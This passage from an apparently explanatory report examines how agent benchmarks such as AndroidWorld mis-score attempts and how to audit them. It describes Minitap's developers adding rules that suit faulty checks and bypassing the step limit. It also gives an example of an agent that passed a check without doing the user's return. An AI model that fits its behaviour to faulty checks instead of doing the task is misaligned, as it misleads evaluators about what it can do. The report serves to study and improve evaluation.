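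| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks passed at least once | 116 of 116 (100%) |
| Attempts passed | 341 of 348 (98.0%) |
| Tasks passed all three times | 109 of 116 (94.0%) |

These results are compatible with Zhang's because a faulty check still accepts something. To pass, the agent has to produce the result that the check requires, even when another result would be just as good or better. The first version of Minitap and its variants failed the expense task in all 24 attempts. Favreau and colleagues then added general rules to the agent's instructions, several of which suit the faulty checks:

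- Words that mark which records to copy are not part of the record. This removes ". Reimbursable." from the expense notes.
- A name given with an extension must keep it, even if the app shows the format beside the name. In an app that adds the extension itself, this would probably produce the doubled extension that the audio check requires.
- "A new line" between blocks of text means an empty line. AndroidWorld's note-merging instruction is unclear on this point.
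- An item exactly at a limit counts unless the instruction says "strictly". One calendar question asks for the first event after a given time, such as 3pm, and the check expects an event that starts at exactly that time.

The researchers disclose these rules and describe two of them, on marking words and empty lines, as only borderline general. Some of the rules are sensible conventions, but the researchers developed the agent over 27 rounds on AndroidWorld tasks, using the official checks to decide success. Their final test used three new seeds, which change the names, dates and amounts but keep the same checking code. This can reveal whether the agent has memorised particular values, but not whether it has adapted to faults in the checks.

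The 92 small web tasks adapted for Android provide better evidence because the team did not use them during development. On these tasks, the final version scored 7.1 points higher than the first, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 14.7. The changes probably help beyond AndroidWorld, but this result doesn't show how much of the improvement on AndroidWorld came from fitting its checks.

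AndroidWorld's maintainers can conclude from the perfect score that each template's check accepts at least one result for at least one set of random values. The score could include false passes, so it doesn't show that Minitap completed all 116 tasks correctly.

At least one of the seven failures may be due to a flaw in the benchmark. The sports app's tasks sometimes name an activity "skate boarding", while other records in the app use "skateboarding". An agent that adds up both can get a different total from the checker. This affected one final attempt, which failed.

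On 9 November 2026, AndroidWorld's public leaderboard listed five other agents at 100%, each from a single run. An agent that copied the expense notes exactly could not score 100% in a single run with the official check. Small differences near the top of the leaderboard may therefore reflect which agents happen to produce the results the checks require.

#### The missing step limit

AndroidWorld's step limit had no effect on Minitap, because Favreau and colleagues ran each complete task as a single AndroidWorld step. Their own limits were an hour per task and 1,500 steps inside the agent's software. In 35 of the 341 successful attempts, the agent used more taps, swipes and other device actions than AndroidWorld allows. Counting those 35 as failures leaves 306 successes in 348 attempts, or 87.9%.

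In Zhang's test, Minitap scored 77.6% under the official limit. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different language models, versions of the agent and ways of counting actions.

### Audits of computer and tool-use benchmarks

Zhang's corrections addressed particular faults, so they don't show how often AndroidWorld's verdicts are wrong overall. Estimating that requires people to review a sample of attempts, which researchers have done for several benchmarks that don't involve phones.

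In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible or the environment was broken. One desktop task, for example, required information about the battery on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

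| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop apps) | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

OSWorld is the closest of the five to AndroidWorld, because its checks read files and application data after the attempt. Its false fails came from valid solutions that the checks had not allowed for. WorkArena also checks stored records, and the reviewers found no errors there, but the samples are too small for a firm comparison. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 25% for OSWorld and zero to about 14% for WorkArena.

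The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't be added to a benchmark score. If the rate were the same for every agent, it would amount to 9.2% of all attempts by an agent that passes 40% of the time and 3.1% by one that passes 80%. But the rate will probably rise as agents improve, because they make fewer real mistakes and the checks' errors make up more of the remaining failures. In Zhang's study, the corrections overturned 6 of ScopeAct's 19 official failures and 12 of Minitap's 37, almost a third of each.

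The reviewers' judgements also varied. Two language models examined all 150 recordings, and two groups of people examined 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts that reviewers judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. Without screenshots, both models found fewer false fails, with one finding 8 instead of 14 and the other 6 instead of 10.

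Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they could not estimate how often checks pass failed attempts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) reviewed both passes and failures for agents that call software tools directly. Three experts disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts (18.5%). In the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, they found eight false fails and three false passes among 112 tasks. In one false pass, the user wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the user to a human without making the return. The database was unchanged, and the check passed the attempt because it did not explicitly require the return. A do-nothing test would probably have revealed the fault.

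That audit used one agent per benchmark, and its team was also proposing its own benchmark as an alternative. Neither audit included a phone benchmark, so the error rates they found give a reason to audit AndroidWorld but can't be used to estimate its error rate.

### Sampling passes as well as failures

Reviewers who check only an agent's failures can't tell whether its score is too low or too high, because they don't know how many passes were false. Suppose an agent passes 280 of 348 attempts on a phone benchmark (80.5%), and reviewers who examine all 68 failures find that it had completed the task in eight of them. If every pass was right, the agent succeeded in 288 attempts, or 82.8%. If 10% of the passes were false, it succeeded in 280 − 28 + 8 = 260, or 74.7%.

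To find out, the reviewers also need to examine passes. Suppose they choose 100 of the 280 at random and find four false ones. The best estimate is that 4% of the passes are false. A 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages, is:

```
p = 4/100 = 0.04     n = 100     z = 1.96

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                    = 0.057
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.041
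```

The interval runs from 0.057 − 0.041 to 0.057 + 0.041, or from 1.6% to 9.8%. Applying those rates to all 280 passes and adding the eight false fails gives the agent's likely success rate:

| Rate of false passes | False passes among 280 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (low end) | 4 | 284 (81.6%) |
| 4.0% (estimate) | 11 | 277 (79.6%) |
| 9.8% (high end) | 28 | 260 (74.7%) |

The reviewers found 12 wrong verdicts, but the original score of 80.5% still lies inside this range because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Even if the reviewers had found no false passes in a sample of 100, the interval for the false-pass rate would extend to 3.7%, or about ten of the 280.

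The calculation treats the 100 passes as independent, but the three attempts at a task share the same checking code, so one fault may affect all of them. Spreading the sample over as many templates as possible will usually reveal more faults. Favreau and colleagues account for the dependence between attempts in their own confidence intervals by resampling tasks first and then the attempts within each task.

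Reviewers should not know the checker's verdict, so their sample should include both passed and failed attempts, because reviewers given only failures would know what the checker decided. They need the screenshots and the final stored data, because a wrong database row may never have appeared on the screen. Two people should judge each attempt separately, and a third should settle disagreements. If the evidence is insufficient, they should mark the case as unclear.

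Reviewing attempts by hand takes a manageable amount of time. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 10.8 minutes of expert time per task. At that rate, reviewing 68 failures and 100 passes would take about 30 hours, and reviewing all 348 attempts would take about 63 hours. The sample should include attempts by several agents, because Zhang's corrections changed 12 results for one agent and none for another.

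### What to publish with a score

Minitap's results would look quite different if Favreau and colleagues had published only the 100%. Because they also give the average, the number of attempts over the step limit and the rules they added, readers can decide for themselves what the score means. A benchmark report should include at least the following:

| What to publish | What it lets readers do |
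|---|---|
| The exact version of the checking code, the apps and Android | Run the same checks, or find out whether a known fault affects the score |
| Every correction, with results before and after it | Compare the score with others that used the official checks |
| The step and time limits, and what counts as a step | Separate better agents from agents that had more attempts at recovery |
| The number of attempts per task and how the score combines them | Tell one success in three attempts from three in three |
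| Attempts that the checker or reviewers could not resolve | Calculate the lowest and highest possible score |
| The number of passes and failures that people reviewed, and the errors they found | Judge whether a gap between two agents is larger than the likely error |

Researchers should decide how to count unresolved attempts before they see the results. Favreau and colleagues excluded several known faulty cases when deciding whether their agent was ready, but they counted every case in the final evaluation, including an ambiguous question about skateboarding. Counting every case prevents researchers from dropping one because their agent failed it.

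Each correction should go through the near-miss tests before anyone adopts it. If the researchers release the recordings and final databases, other people can look for false passes that the researchers missed.
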